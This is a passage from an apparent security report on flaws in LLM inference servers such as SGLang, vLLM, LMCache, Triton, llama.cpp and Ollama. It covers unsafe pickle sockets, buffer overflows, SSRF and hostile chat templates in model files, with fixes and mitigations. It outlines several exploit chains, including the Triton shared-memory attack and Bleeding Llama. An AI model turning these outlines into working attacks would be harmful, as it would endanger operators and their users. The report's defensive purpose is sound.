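| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack instead of pickle | Fixed in June 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | None | Unpatched in November 2025 |
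| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete fixes | Further pickle flaws in 2026 |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) records that vLLM's maintainers left this flaw in the old V0 engine, although Oligo lists vLLM as fixed. Anyone still running V0 across several machines is vulnerable.

Sarathi-Serve and SGLang were the two projects without a complete fix or replacement when Oligo published its report in November 2025, as The Hacker News also reported. Sarathi-Serve is a research project, so fewer companies are likely to depend on it. Anyone who uses it should assume the flaw remains unless they have checked the code. SGLang matters much more because it runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

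### SGLang after the ShadowMQ report

In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more flaws of the same kind in SGLang. CVE-2026-3059 was in the part that generates images and video, and CVE-2026-3060 was in a system for running a model's encoder separately. Orca Security, which found them, scored both at 9.8 because the sockets listened on every network interface and unpickled any message. Attackers could exploit each flaw only if an operator had switched on the affected feature. Version 0.5.10 fixed both.

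A third flaw, CVE-2026-3989, was in a script that replays saved crash data. The fix, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), replaced the ordinary loader with a restricted one, which still reads pickles but refuses functions and classes that its rules don't permit. The protection depends on those rules, and SecureLayer7 argues that researchers have repeatedly found ways around such restrictions.

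CVE-2026-7301 followed two months later, in the scheduler of the same image and video system. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes the scheduler as open to every network interface by default. Antiproof, whose researchers found the flaw, says instead that the code listens only on localhost by default, but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide changes this to all interfaces. Under either account, an operator who follows the guide opens the scheduler to every interface.

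In July, CERT/CC described another socket that unpickles incoming data, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup system for models that are split into "experts". By then, SGLang's maintainers had begun moving the code to msgpack, but the setting that keeps pickle for messages between processes was still on by default. CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off.

SGLang reached version 1.0.0 on 4 December 2026. LMSYS, the organisation behind the engine, acknowledges in *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) that it put speed of development ahead of stable interfaces for most of SGLang's history. That concerns compatibility rather than security, but it fits Oligo's explanation that developers borrow code because the field moves so fast. Operators who upgrade should check the pickle setting themselves instead of assuming that the new version turned it off. In November, an intruder broke into the hosting company NEAR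 AI through a code-execution flaw in SGLang, although NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) doesn't specify whether pickle was involved.

### LMCache: pickle inside a safer format

MessagePack, or msgpack, is a compact format for plain data such as numbers, text and lists. It also has extension types, which let a developer attach raw bytes and decide how the receiving program should interpret them. If the program loads those bytes as a Python pickle, it loses the safety of a plain-data format, because loading a pickle can run code chosen by the sender.

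LMCache, open-source software that stores KV cache and shares it between processes of engines such as vLLM, had this flaw. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the engine's workers reach it through a ZeroMQ socket without a login. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that in CVE-2026-105192, the server unpickled one type of content while reading a message's arguments, before checking the message's type. A single message could therefore run the sender's code.

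The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026. It affects versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5, the first of which came out a year after Meta's patch. By default the server listens only on localhost, so other machines can't reach it. But LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made the server listen on every network interface, so operators who copied it lost that protection, perhaps without noticing. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, the account with full rights inside the container.

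LMCache used inside a single vLLM process doesn't open this socket, and the 9.8 score applies only to a server that other machines can reach.

No fix existed on the day of disclosure, but one followed within nine days. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 removes pickle from the socket and accepts only a fixed list of data types. It also keeps the example deployments on localhost and runs the containers under an ordinary account. Because the new version changes the message format, operators will probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together. JFrog's advisory gives operators who exposed the old version no way to tell whether someone has already attacked their server.

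OffSeq classifies the flaw as missing authentication (CWE-306), not unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). Both descriptions are accurate, but a count of deserialization flaws based on such labels would miss it, which is a reason to treat the earlier ranking of weaknesses as approximate.

vLLM's V1 engine has a similar design with one important difference. vLLM's *serial_utils*, the documentation for its message code, shows msgpack extension types that can carry pickles. The receiving process unpickles them only if the operator has turned on a setting whose name includes the words "insecure serialization", and otherwise rejects the message. Operators should leave it off unless something they need depends on it.

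Other projects have made the original mistake. The inference project KTransformers opened a scheduler socket on all interfaces and unpickled incoming messages in versions up to 0.5.3, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210*. The inference engine LMDeploy used recv_pyobj for messages between machines that share the work of serving a model. LMDeploy checked the type of each message only after unpickling it, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026). The flaw affects only servers that split the work this way, and version 0.16.0 fixes it, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-76850*.

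### A request field that carries a function

An operator could limit the danger in all these engines by blocking outside access to the internal sockets. This doesn't work for SGLang's CVE-2026-7304, because the serialized object arrives in an ordinary request to the public API.

The flaw is in SGLang's custom logit processors. A logit processor is a function that adjusts the logits before the engine picks the next token, for example to ban certain words or force the answer into a fixed structure. Users wanted to supply their own without changing SGLang or restarting the server, so the developers let the client write the processor in Python and send it with the request.

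The client packs the function with dill, a library that extends pickle to more kinds of objects, including functions defined inside other functions. It then encodes the result as text and puts it in a field of the request. The server decodes the text and unpacks the function with dill. An attacker's code runs during unpacking, before the server tries to use the function, so the attacker doesn't have to supply a working logit processor.

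The feature is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends turning it on for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, two popular open-weight models. Many operators may therefore have enabled it by following the instructions. The switch applies to the whole server process, so an operator can't enable the feature for colleagues while disabling it for the public on the same server.

The feature thus extended the use of pickle from internal messages to API requests. Developers could at least argue that pickle was safe between an engine's own processes, because only their own code would send the messages. That argument doesn't apply to a request field, because an API is meant to receive input from strangers. The feature also lets the weakest attackers, clients who can only send requests, exploit the flaw.

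CERT/CC describes CVE-2026-7304 as a flaw in SGLang's image and video system, while Antiproof places it in the main serving code. SecureLayer7 traced the code and found that the same loader handles requests to the ordinary text and chat endpoints, which supports Antiproof's account. Companies that serve only text models may therefore be vulnerable too.

SGLang's maintainers had not responded to CERT/CC when it disclosed the flaw in May. Kodem's *CVE-2026-7304* lists versions 0.4.1.post7 to 0.5.12 as affected and, as of late July, listed no fixed version. Both accounts predate version 1.0.0. Until the project's own advisory names a fixed release, it is safest to start the server without the option.

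An operator who needs the feature can put a gateway with a login in front of the engine. This reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't remove the flaw, because any customer, or a thief with a customer's key, could still run code on the server. SGLang's new router can't replace such a gateway because it doesn't check clients' API keys, according to *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the release. The gateway could also reject any request that contains the field, but then clients couldn't use the feature.

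Replacing dill with JSON would not preserve the feature either, since the feature exists to send code. SecureLayer7 instead proposes a registry: the operator installs approved processors when the server starts, and clients request one by name. Clients could no longer write new processors on the spot, but the operator would decide what code runs, which seems a worthwhile trade-off for a server with outside customers.

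### What each repair stops

Authentication controls who can send a message. In NVIDIA's repair for TensorRT-LLM, the sender attaches a code to the message,

t = HMAC(k, m)

where m is the message, k is a secret key that the engine's processes share, and HMAC is a standard function for computing such codes. The receiver computes the code again with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two differ. Someone who can reach the socket but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid code. This only works if the receiver checks the code before unpickling.

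HMAC doesn't make pickle itself any safer. An attacker who takes over one process can read the key and sign a harmful message, which the other processes will then unpickle. HMAC would not have stopped the spread from vLLM's primary machine to its secondary ones, because the primary needs the key to do its job. It also doesn't hide the contents of messages or, on its own, prevent an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again. TLS encryption, which Oligo also recommends, would protect against eavesdropping but not against a compromised sender.

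A data-only format, such as plain JSON or msgpack without pickled extensions, limits what a message can contain, so just unpacking a message can't run code, even if the sender is compromised. For this flaw, that is a stronger guarantee than authentication, and it still holds if an attacker steals a key or an operator opens the wrong port. The drawback is mainly extra work for developers, who have to define every type of message and write code to rebuild the objects.

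But messages that are safe to unpack can still carry harmful commands. If a cache server has no login, anyone who can reach it may be able to read or change entries with valid messages. A GitHub user alleged in October that LMCache allowed unauthenticated access to different customers' cached data, although the maintainers had not confirmed this when The Hacker News reported it. In vLLM before version 0.30.0, one malformed value in a request could also crash an engine connected to LMCache's multiprocess server. Avoiding pickle doesn't prevent memory errors either, such as the flaw in llama.cpp's protocol for remote workers.

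Keeping a socket on localhost or behind a firewall limits who can connect and is often the only measure available before a patch arrives. But it is easy to undo, as the LMCache and SGLang examples show, and it may not cover outgoing connections. In LMDeploy, the attacker could send a request specifying the address the engine should connect to. The engine then fetched the harmful message from the attacker's machine, so blocking incoming connections to the internal socket would not have helped. A firewall would also have to restrict the engine's outgoing connections.

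An engine that spans several machines needs more than one of these measures, because each covers a different failure. A data-only format should come first, because it prevents a message from directly running code when the server unpacks it. Authentication then keeps strangers from sending valid commands, and running the engine under an account with few rights limits what an attacker can do if both fail. LMCache's fix includes the new format and the ordinary account, but OffSeq lists no login for the socket among the changes. Operators who share the cache between machines should still keep that socket on a network they trust.

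## Requests that corrupt memory or misdirect the server

A data-only message can't run code while the server unpacks it, but it can still cause harm when the server acts on its contents. A number in a request can make compiled code read or write the wrong part of memory. A web address can make the server connect to a machine that the client can't reach. Attackers can exploit many of these flaws through the public API, which a firewall has to leave open.

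### Reading and writing outside a buffer

A program keeps a list of numbers in a buffer, a stretch of memory with a fixed length. If the buffer starts at address b and holds n items of s bytes each, item i is at

address(i) = b + i × s, where 0 ≤ i < n

Python checks every array index and stops with an error if it is out of range. C and C++, the languages of most fast numerical code, normally calculate the address and use it without checking. If an attacker can choose the index, or mislead the program about the array's length, the program may access memory outside the array. An out-of-bounds read can reveal other data in the process, such as another user's prompt, and an out-of-bounds write replaces other data.

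OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a simple case in llama.cpp's web server. A request can set how many old tokens to discard when a conversation grows too long for the model. The server didn't check whether this number was negative, and a negative number made it write outside the buffer.

Services written in Python still have memory-corruption flaws because compiled code does most of their computation. vLLM's interface is in Python, but it passes tensors (arrays of numbers) to PyTorch, and pictures and videos to decoding libraries, which are largely compiled C and C++. Python's checks don't cover what that code does with the data it receives. Triton and llama.cpp are themselves mostly C++.

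Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten flaws that its researchers found in llama.cpp by examining where compiled code meets its callers and inputs. Some came from model files, and timing was another weak point. llama.cpp's web server can unload an idle model to save memory, and if it does so while a worker is still handling a request, the worker may use memory that the server has already released. Checking lengths doesn't prevent this error, which is called a use-after-free.

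An attacker who can write outside a buffer often tries to overwrite a pointer, a stored address that the program will follow later. Changing the pointer can send the program to code or data the attacker chose. Operating systems make this harder with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places parts of a program at unpredictable addresses each time it starts. An attacker who doesn't know the addresses has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the server.

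Leaking one address can remove most of this protection, because the distances between items in the same region are often predictable. In one vLLM flaw, an error message revealed an address in the heap, where a program keeps data it creates while running. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), this cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker who had to leak a new address after every crash would still need only about eight attempts on average.

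### The Triton chain

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how outsiders could use a leaked name to access a server's private memory without a leaked address. Triton runs models from many frameworks, each through a separate component called a backend. The Python backend runs models written in Python. Several other backends also depend on it, so operators may be using it without having chosen it.

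The Python backend has a C++ part that receives requests and a second process that runs the model's code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can open by name. This is much faster than sending data between them, but it is safe only while the name stays private. The name contains a long random identifier, so an outsider can't realistically guess it.

The attack needs no login and begins with three steps:

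1. The attacker sends a crafted, very large request. The backend fails to enlarge its shared memory and returns an error message containing the region's full name.
2. The attacker registers that name with Triton. A public function lets clients register shared memory of their own, so that they can exchange large tensors with the server without sending them over the network. The function didn't check whether a region belonged to the client or to Triton itself.
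3. The attacker sends ordinary inference requests that use the region for input or output. Triton then reads the backend's private data as if it were the client's tensor, or writes the model's output over that data.

The region also holds the control data that the two processes use to communicate. Wiz says an attacker could achieve remote code execution by changing structures that contain pointers, and so reaching memory outside the region, or by forging messages in the queue between the processes. Wiz withheld the details of both methods, including how to alter the structures, what to put in the messages and how to turn either into a running command. Its account fully explains the reading and writing, but readers cannot use it to verify that either method leads to code execution.

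Results from Pwn2Own make that step more credible. In this contest, researchers win money for breaking into widely used products within a time limit, and the vendors learn about the flaws. At the Berlin event in May 2025, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang chained four bugs for the first full win against Triton and earned $30,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025). Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, later credited the pair with two flaws in closely related code:

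- *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a crafted internal message that makes Triton write past the end of a buffer.
- *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes a read past the end of a data structure, caused by unchecked input.

Neither flaw requires a login, and each can help an attacker run code as root when combined with other bugs. The advisories don't connect them to Wiz's chain, but they show that others could use errors in Triton's internal messages and shared memory to take control of the server.

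Wiz's team also tried to exploit Triton on the contest's first day, 15 May, but ran out of time (Zero Day Initiative, 2025). Wiz reported its chain to NVIDIA the same day. The failure is only weak evidence that the chain doesn't work, because a working exploit can be too slow or unreliable for a contest, and the results don't list the flaws the team used.

Trend Micro reports that eight of researchers' nine attempts on Triton succeeded, but only one revealed anything new to NVIDIA. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) describes at least one case in which NVIDIA knew about the bug but hadn't yet patched it. If several teams could find exploitable bugs before users had the fixes, criminals probably could too. Some Triton bugs weren't deeply hidden. In *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (Trail of Bits, 2025), a security engineer recounts finding two remotely accessible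 memory bugs during the first month in the job. Automated tools flagged possible problems, but the engineer had to analyse the code by hand to show that an attacker could exploit them.

NVIDIA published fixes for Wiz's chain on 4 August 2025, 81 days after the report. Operators need version 25.07 of both Triton and its Python backend. According to Kovacs's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, two of the chain's three CVEs are high severity and one is medium. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives the out-of-bounds write a severity score of 8.1. An operator who fixed only critical flaws would have skipped all three, although together they could give an outsider control of the whole server.

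In September, after the first fix, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) described another shared memory flaw, which let an attacker find and access the Python backend's region and corrupt memory. NVIDIA mentions only denial of service as a possible result. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists 25.08 as the fixed version.

NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04* makes a broader change by turning off clients' shared memory by default. This disables the function the attacker needed in the second step, unless the operator turns it back on. Operators whose clients all run on other machines lose little by leaving it off, because those clients can't share memory with the server. Turning off shared memory doesn't protect against memory errors elsewhere in Triton, and the same release fixes a use-after-free and several integer overflows, in which a calculated size becomes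 too large for the space that stores it.

### Memory flaws in vLLM and llama.cpp

Three other flaws show how much the danger depends on which features an operator uses.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM video processing (CVE-2026-22778) | A server running a video model | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM prompt embeddings (CVE-2025-62164) | Access to the completions API | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
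| llama.cpp worker protocol (CVE-2026-137567) | Network access to a running RPC server | b11450 to before b12658 | b12658 |

**Video.** GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack on vLLM's video processing that combines two flaws. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned its image library's error message to the client, including a memory address. After obtaining this address, the attacker sends a link to a malicious video. While processing the video, a JPEG2000 decoder in libraries that vLLM uses writes past the end of its buffer. With the leaked address, the attacker can use this write to run commands on the server.

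vLLM requires no login by default, but setting an API key didn't stop the attack either. One route, called invocations, processed the request before checking the key. A gateway that checked keys itself and blocked that route would have kept out strangers, though not customers.

The repair for the leak was incomplete. vLLM's developers wrote a filter that removes memory addresses from error messages and applied it at four places in the interface that follows OpenAI's format. Six days later, they added an interface in Anthropic's format without the filter, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026). By late May 2026, five places in the code returned unfiltered errors, including two in the real-time speech interface. A general error handler would have filtered errors from ordinary web requests, but the new code caught those errors and sent its own replies, so they never reached the handler.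 The handler didn't cover the speech interface, which uses WebSocket, a protocol for lasting connections. The last affected version is 0.23.0. The leak has a severity score of only 5.3 because an address alone gives an attacker no control.

**Prompt embeddings.** A client can send prompt embeddings to vLLM instead of text. These are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens, and they arrive as a saved PyTorch tensor. vLLM loaded the tensor in PyTorch's restricted mode, which is meant to block the code execution that pickle files allow. But vLLM didn't check the numbers inside the tensor.

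The problem arises with sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. To expand one into an ordinary tensor of n values, the program goes through each position p and value v and sets

dense[p] = v, which is safe only if 0 ≤ p < n

PyTorch used to check the positions by default. Since version 2.8.0, programs have had to enable the check themselves, and vLLM did not, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025). A false position could therefore cause an out-of-bounds write, leading to a crash and potentially remote code execution. Someone reviewing only vLLM's code could easily have missed this, because the dangerous change was in PyTorch.

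vLLM's repair turned the check on while loading a tensor and then restored the earlier setting. That setting applies to the whole process, however, and vLLM can load several parts of one prompt at the same time. One part could finish and switch the check off while another still needed it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* lists versions from 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 as affected, if the operator has enabled prompt embeddings.

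The original flaw scored 8.8. The NixOS security tracker gives the bypass 6.3, with only a low effect on availability, but that may be too low because an invalid tensor reaches the same unsafe step. Versions 0.20.2 to 0.23.0 also had the address leak from the Anthropic-format interface, so some servers had both an unsafe write and a way to learn an address. Neither advisory describes an attack combining them, and the leaked address may not be useful. Upgrading to 0.26.0 or later removes both problems.

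llama.cpp includes an optional RPC server, which lets one computer use the memory and processors of others to run a model. The server has no login. When a client asks it to copy data from one tensor to another, the server normally checks that the destination lies inside a buffer. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server skipped this check when the destination tensor was empty, so the copy could write to memory outside the buffer.

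The attacker doesn't need a separate leak, because a protocol command reveals where a buffer starts. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the flaw a critical CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. The fix came out on 24 November 2026, two days before disclosure, and Faisal found no reports of attacks. Someone who runs llama.cpp on one machine and has never started the RPC server isn't affected.

This component has long had similar flaws. In 2024, clients could write to arbitrary addresses by supplying a pointer, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024). NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes another skipped bounds check, which an attacker could combine with leaked addresses to run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-78147* records a further flaw in the function that skipped this check.

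These repeated flaws suggest a weakness in the protocol's design. It handles raw memory addresses for clients it doesn't authenticate, so fixing one flaw may leave others. llama.cpp's developers call the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and say never to run it on an open network. Operators should follow that advice even after updating.

### Links that misdirect the server

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gives the server an address, and the server fetches it from inside the private network. The attack needs no memory error. Servers for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are natural targets because they download pictures from links in requests.

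LMDeploy, the engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched any web address that a client supplied. According to its maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-33626, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the image-loading function didn't check for private or internal addresses. A client could therefore make LMDeploy send requests to a database on the same machine, another server in the data centre or the cloud's internal credential service.

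How much the attacker can learn depends on the response. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) explains that even when the address belonged to a database, the resulting error could confirm that something was listening there. Such errors are enough to map parts of a private network. It is less clear that an attacker could steal credentials. Sysdig warns that one successful fetch from the credential service could compromise a cloud account, but that service replies with text, which an image loader would normally reject. The report doesn't show how an attacker would get the text back.

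LMDeploy 0.12.3 checks addresses before fetching them. Attackers can get around some checks of this kind, so Sysdig also recommends controls outside the engine:

- **Restricting outgoing connections.** The server should be able to reach only its model storage and logging services. This limits any SSRF flaw, but it also blocks ordinary picture links, so customers would have to upload their pictures.
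- **Requiring Amazon's newer credential service.** This version, IMDSv2, gives credentials only to a program that has first obtained a session token. A flaw that can only fetch a page can't make the request for that token. Sysdig considers this the most cost-effective control, though it doesn't protect internal databases.
- **Removing links at a proxy.** Operators who can't upgrade can strip or rewrite picture links before requests reach LMDeploy, or turn off vision models.

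### How quickly an attack followed

The advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026. Shortly after, Sysdig set up a honeypot with a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing.

The interval depends on which publication date it is measured from. LMDeploy's maintainers had already published the advisory on the project's GitHub page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves out the earlier period because such pages are hard to search, and people have to watch each project separately to notice a new advisory. But someone who was watching LMDeploy would have had that extra time.

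The attacker sent ten requests from one address in Hong Kong over about eight minutes. They included attempts to:

- fetch cloud credentials from Amazon's internal service
- find Redis and MySQL databases and other web services on the same machine
- make the server contact an outside address, to confirm that it could
- list LMDeploy's other functions
- disconnect one engine from another in a deployment that splits the work between machines.

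The last attempt didn't use the SSRF flaw. LMDeploy's functions for managing split deployments required no login by default, so an attacker could call them directly. Seven months later, OffSeq's entry for CVE-2026-137657 described another function in the same system that lets anyone exhaust the server's memory without logging in.

Sysdig's honeypot recorded an attack on this flaw within half a day of the main listing. Sysdig could see only its own machines, so earlier attacks may have happened elsewhere. A single attack on a decoy can't establish how many real servers attackers tried or broke into, or how soon they typically attack other flaws. The Hong Kong address may have belonged to a proxy or a rented machine.

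No public exploit code existed at the time. The advisory named the file, the request field and the missing check, so the attacker probably worked from its text. Sysdig argues that AI models speed up this step by turning a detailed advisory into a working exploit. That is plausible, but the ten requests are not enough to tell whether the attacker used an AI model.

Attackers targeted LMDeploy even though it had only 7,798 stars on GitHub, roughly a tenth as many as vLLM or Ollama. An operator who installs patches once a month could have stayed exposed for weeks after this attack. Restricting the server's outgoing connections in advance would have limited the damage during that time, even if nobody had read the advisory.

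## Model files that attack the server loading them

An attacker can also put a malicious number in a model file that a server will load. Operators usually download these files themselves, but Ollama also accepts them from anyone who can reach its API, so a client can attack it by sending its own file.

### What a model file holds besides weights

The weights take up nearly all of a model file, but an engine can't use them without other information. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use for compressed models, keeps everything in one file. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification from the developers of the library underneath llama.cpp, a file has four parts in this order:

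1. a short header with the format version, the number of tensors and the number of settings
2. the settings, including the model's architecture, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template
3. an entry for each tensor, with its name, dimensions, number type and the position where its data starts
4. the weights themselves.

A tensor's entry doesn't include the length of its data, so the engine has to calculate it. For an uncompressed tensor with dimensions d₁, d₂ and so on, and s bytes per value, the data fits in the file only if

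o + s × d₁ × d₂ × … ≤ L

where o is the starting position and L is the total length of the weight data. The specification requires all tensors to fit, but an attacker can write a file that breaks the rule, so every engine has to check. The multiplication itself can also go wrong. A counter that holds only the numbers 0 to 255 gives 16 × 17 as 16 instead of 272, because it starts again from zero. GGUF's dimensions are 64-bit numbers, which can overflow in the same way if an attacker makes them large enough, and a tensor that is far too big would then pass the check.

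The tokenizer data is a set of lists, such as the tokens and their scores, which should all have the same length. An engine that looks up each token's score will read past the end of a shorter score list unless it compares the lengths first.

The chat template is usually written in the Jinja language. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* (2026), by the developers of the inference library NobodyWho, notes that Jinja has loops, conditions and variables, and that the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long. The engine runs the template every time someone adds a message. A GGUF file can also recommend sampling settings, which control how the engine picks each token.

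Other models come as a folder, with the weights in one or more files and the template, tokenizer and settings in separate ones. If the engine doesn't support a model's architecture, the publisher may add Python files that define it. Transformers, vLLM and SGLang are meant to run these files only if the operator turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

| Content | What reads it | Assumption | Result if the assumption is false |
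|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor sizes and positions | Weight loader or format converter | The file contains as much data as it declares | The engine reads outside its buffer |
| Tokenizer lists | Tokenizer | Matching lists have equal lengths | A lookup goes past the end of a list |
| Chat template | Template interpreter | The template only lays out text | The publisher's commands run on the server |
| Sampling settings | Sampler | The values suit the model | Answers get worse or change |
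| Python code | Python | The publisher is honest | The publisher gets all the engine's rights |

### Bleeding Llama

Ollama can convert an uploaded model to a different number format, usually to save memory. In Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482), the converter used the size declared in the file without comparing it with the data that was actually there. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the technical report on the flaw, describes an attack that takes three requests and no login:

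1. The attacker uploads a GGUF file with a tensor that declares far more values than the file contains.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from the file in another number format. The converter reads past the end of the data and copies whatever it finds there into the new model.
3. The attacker asks Ollama to publish the new model to a server that the attacker controls.

Suppose a file declares 1,000 two-byte values but holds only 100. The real data takes up 200 bytes, but the converter reads the declared 2,000, so it also reads the next 1,800 bytes of Ollama's memory, which belong to something else. It then writes each value in a four-byte format. The new model has 4,000 bytes of data, 3,600 of which come from memory the attacker should not be able to see.

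Most conversions would corrupt the stolen data, because compressed formats discard some of each number's precision. But converting two-byte numbers to four-byte numbers loses nothing, so the attacker can reverse it and recover the original text.

Ollama is written mostly in Go, which normally stops a program when it tries to read outside an array. The conversion code used Go's "unsafe" package, which bypasses this protection, and passed the declared size to a function that read that many values. Cyera found that Ollama used the package nowhere else.

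The third request relied on another missing check. Ollama accepted a web address as a model's name, and when a client asked it to publish that model, it uploaded the file to that address. Without this step, the attacker would have needed another way to collect the stolen data from the server's disk.

### What could leak, and from how many servers

Cyera tested the attack on a server where three users were talking to a Llama 3.1 model. The stolen data included users' prompts, system prompts for other models, and environment variables, which often contain passwords and API keys. When developers connect coding tools such as Claude Code to Ollama, the files and command results those tools handle also pass through Ollama's memory.

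Cyera says the flaw leaks the entire memory of the Ollama process, which is more than its test showed. The test file declared one million values, or about 2 megabytes at two bytes each. An attacker could declare more or repeat the attack, but can't choose what lies after the buffer. A read that continues into memory the process doesn't own would normally crash the process. A patient attacker could probably still collect a lot of data from a busy server, and a single cloud key might be enough to do serious damage elsewhere.

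Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). Cyera's advisory explains that the patch compares the number of values with the buffer's real size before the conversion starts.

Operators had little warning that they needed this update. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama's developers proposed a fix on 25 February. The researcher warned them that users wouldn't know to update quickly unless the release mentioned a security problem. The researcher asked MITRE for a CVE number on 2 March but still had none by late April. The researcher then asked another organisation, Echo, which assigned one in two days. The CVE was published on 1 May, 65 days after the proposed fix. Until then, companies that relied on CVE listings to decide what to patch would not have found the flaw there.

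Cyera gives no counting method or breakdown by version for its estimate of about 300,000 exposed servers, so we can't tell how many had the flaw, and some may already have been running 0.17.1. The estimate is also well above the earlier counts, so it is best treated as a rough upper estimate of how many servers strangers could reach. Any employee or intruder on a company's private network could have attacked its servers the same way.

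OSV confirms that Ollama listens only on localhost by default, not on every network interface as Cyera's advisory states. A laptop user who kept that default was therefore much less exposed than the advisory suggests.

Operators who can't upgrade immediately can keep strangers out with a firewall and a login. Restricting outgoing connections would also stop Ollama from uploading stolen data to an attacker's server. Anyone who ran an older version on the open internet should replace the keys in its environment variables, because a stolen key still works after an upgrade.

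### A chat template that runs commands

A chat template must read data from the objects it receives, such as the text of each message. Python objects also have internal attributes that lead to their type and from there to other parts of the running program, including functions that run operating-system commands. Jinja's ordinary environment lets a template follow these attributes, so a model's publisher can write a template that formats the conversation and also runs a command.

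Jinja has a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted templates. Jinja's *Sandbox* explains that it raises an error if a template tries to access a private or internal attribute. A stricter version also stops templates from changing the program's lists and dictionaries. A normal chat template doesn't need any of the blocked features to arrange messages, so an engine loses little by using the sandbox.

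SGLang didn't use it in its reranking feature. A reranking model scores how relevant each document is to a query, so that a search system can put the best ones first. CERT/CC traces CVE-2026-5760 to a function called `_get_jinja_env()`, which set up the ordinary environment for the templates used in reranking. An attack depends on three conditions:

- The operator downloads and loads a GGUF file with a hostile template.
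- The template contains text that makes SGLang treat the model as a certain type of reranker.
- Someone sends a request to the reranking endpoint.

The harmful code is already in the template, so an honest user's request can trigger it, and a gateway that checks API keys wouldn't stop the attack. The code runs with the permissions of the SGLang process, which can read the weights, users' requests and any credentials available to it.

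The flaw's severity score is 9.8, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) attributes to CISA. That score is for an attack that needs no user interaction, although an operator has to load the attacker's model. Counting that step as user interaction would lower the score to 8.8. GCVE also lists an EPSS score, the estimated chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It was about 1.1 percent on 13 October 2026, which is low for a critical flaw with public exploit code, perhaps because the attacker first has to persuade someone to use the model.

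SGLang's maintainers have fixed the flaw by switching the reranking feature to Jinja's stricter sandbox, as CERT/CC had recommended. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated database entry, dates the fix to 29 April and places it in version 0.5.11. GCVE's record also limits the flaw to versions before 0.5.11 and links to the same code change. The maintainers hadn't responded when CERT/CC published the flaw on 20 April, and CERT/CC's outdated note still lists no patch.

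### The same mistake in other projects

SGLang's developers repeated a mistake that was already public. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran the chat template from a GGUF file without a sandbox, as OSV describes. They called the flaw Llama Drama (CVE-2024-34359). The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity score as 9.7 and reports that vLLM's developers fixed a related but less severe template problem (CVE-2025-61620, scored 6.5) in late 2025.

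A hostile template is dangerous only in a program that runs it without restrictions. JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* explains that a file built to exploit Llama Drama does nothing harmful in Ollama or in llama-cpp-python 0.2.72 or later. Transformers uses the original Jinja library, while llama.cpp's server has its own implementation, so a template that attacks Python's internal attributes won't necessarily work there. A file that ran without trouble in one engine may therefore still be harmful in another.

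Hostile templates seem to have been very rare in 2024. According to a project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Hugging Face checked more than 116,000 GGUF models after Llama Drama. About 46,000 had a template, which Hugging Face ran in a sandbox and searched for suspicious text. The search flagged around 70 models, but only one turned out to be dangerous, and a researcher had published it to demonstrate the flaw. This is good evidence about one public site at one time, but it can't rule out private files sent to a chosen victim. Attackers have also had more reason to try since SGLang's exploit code became public.

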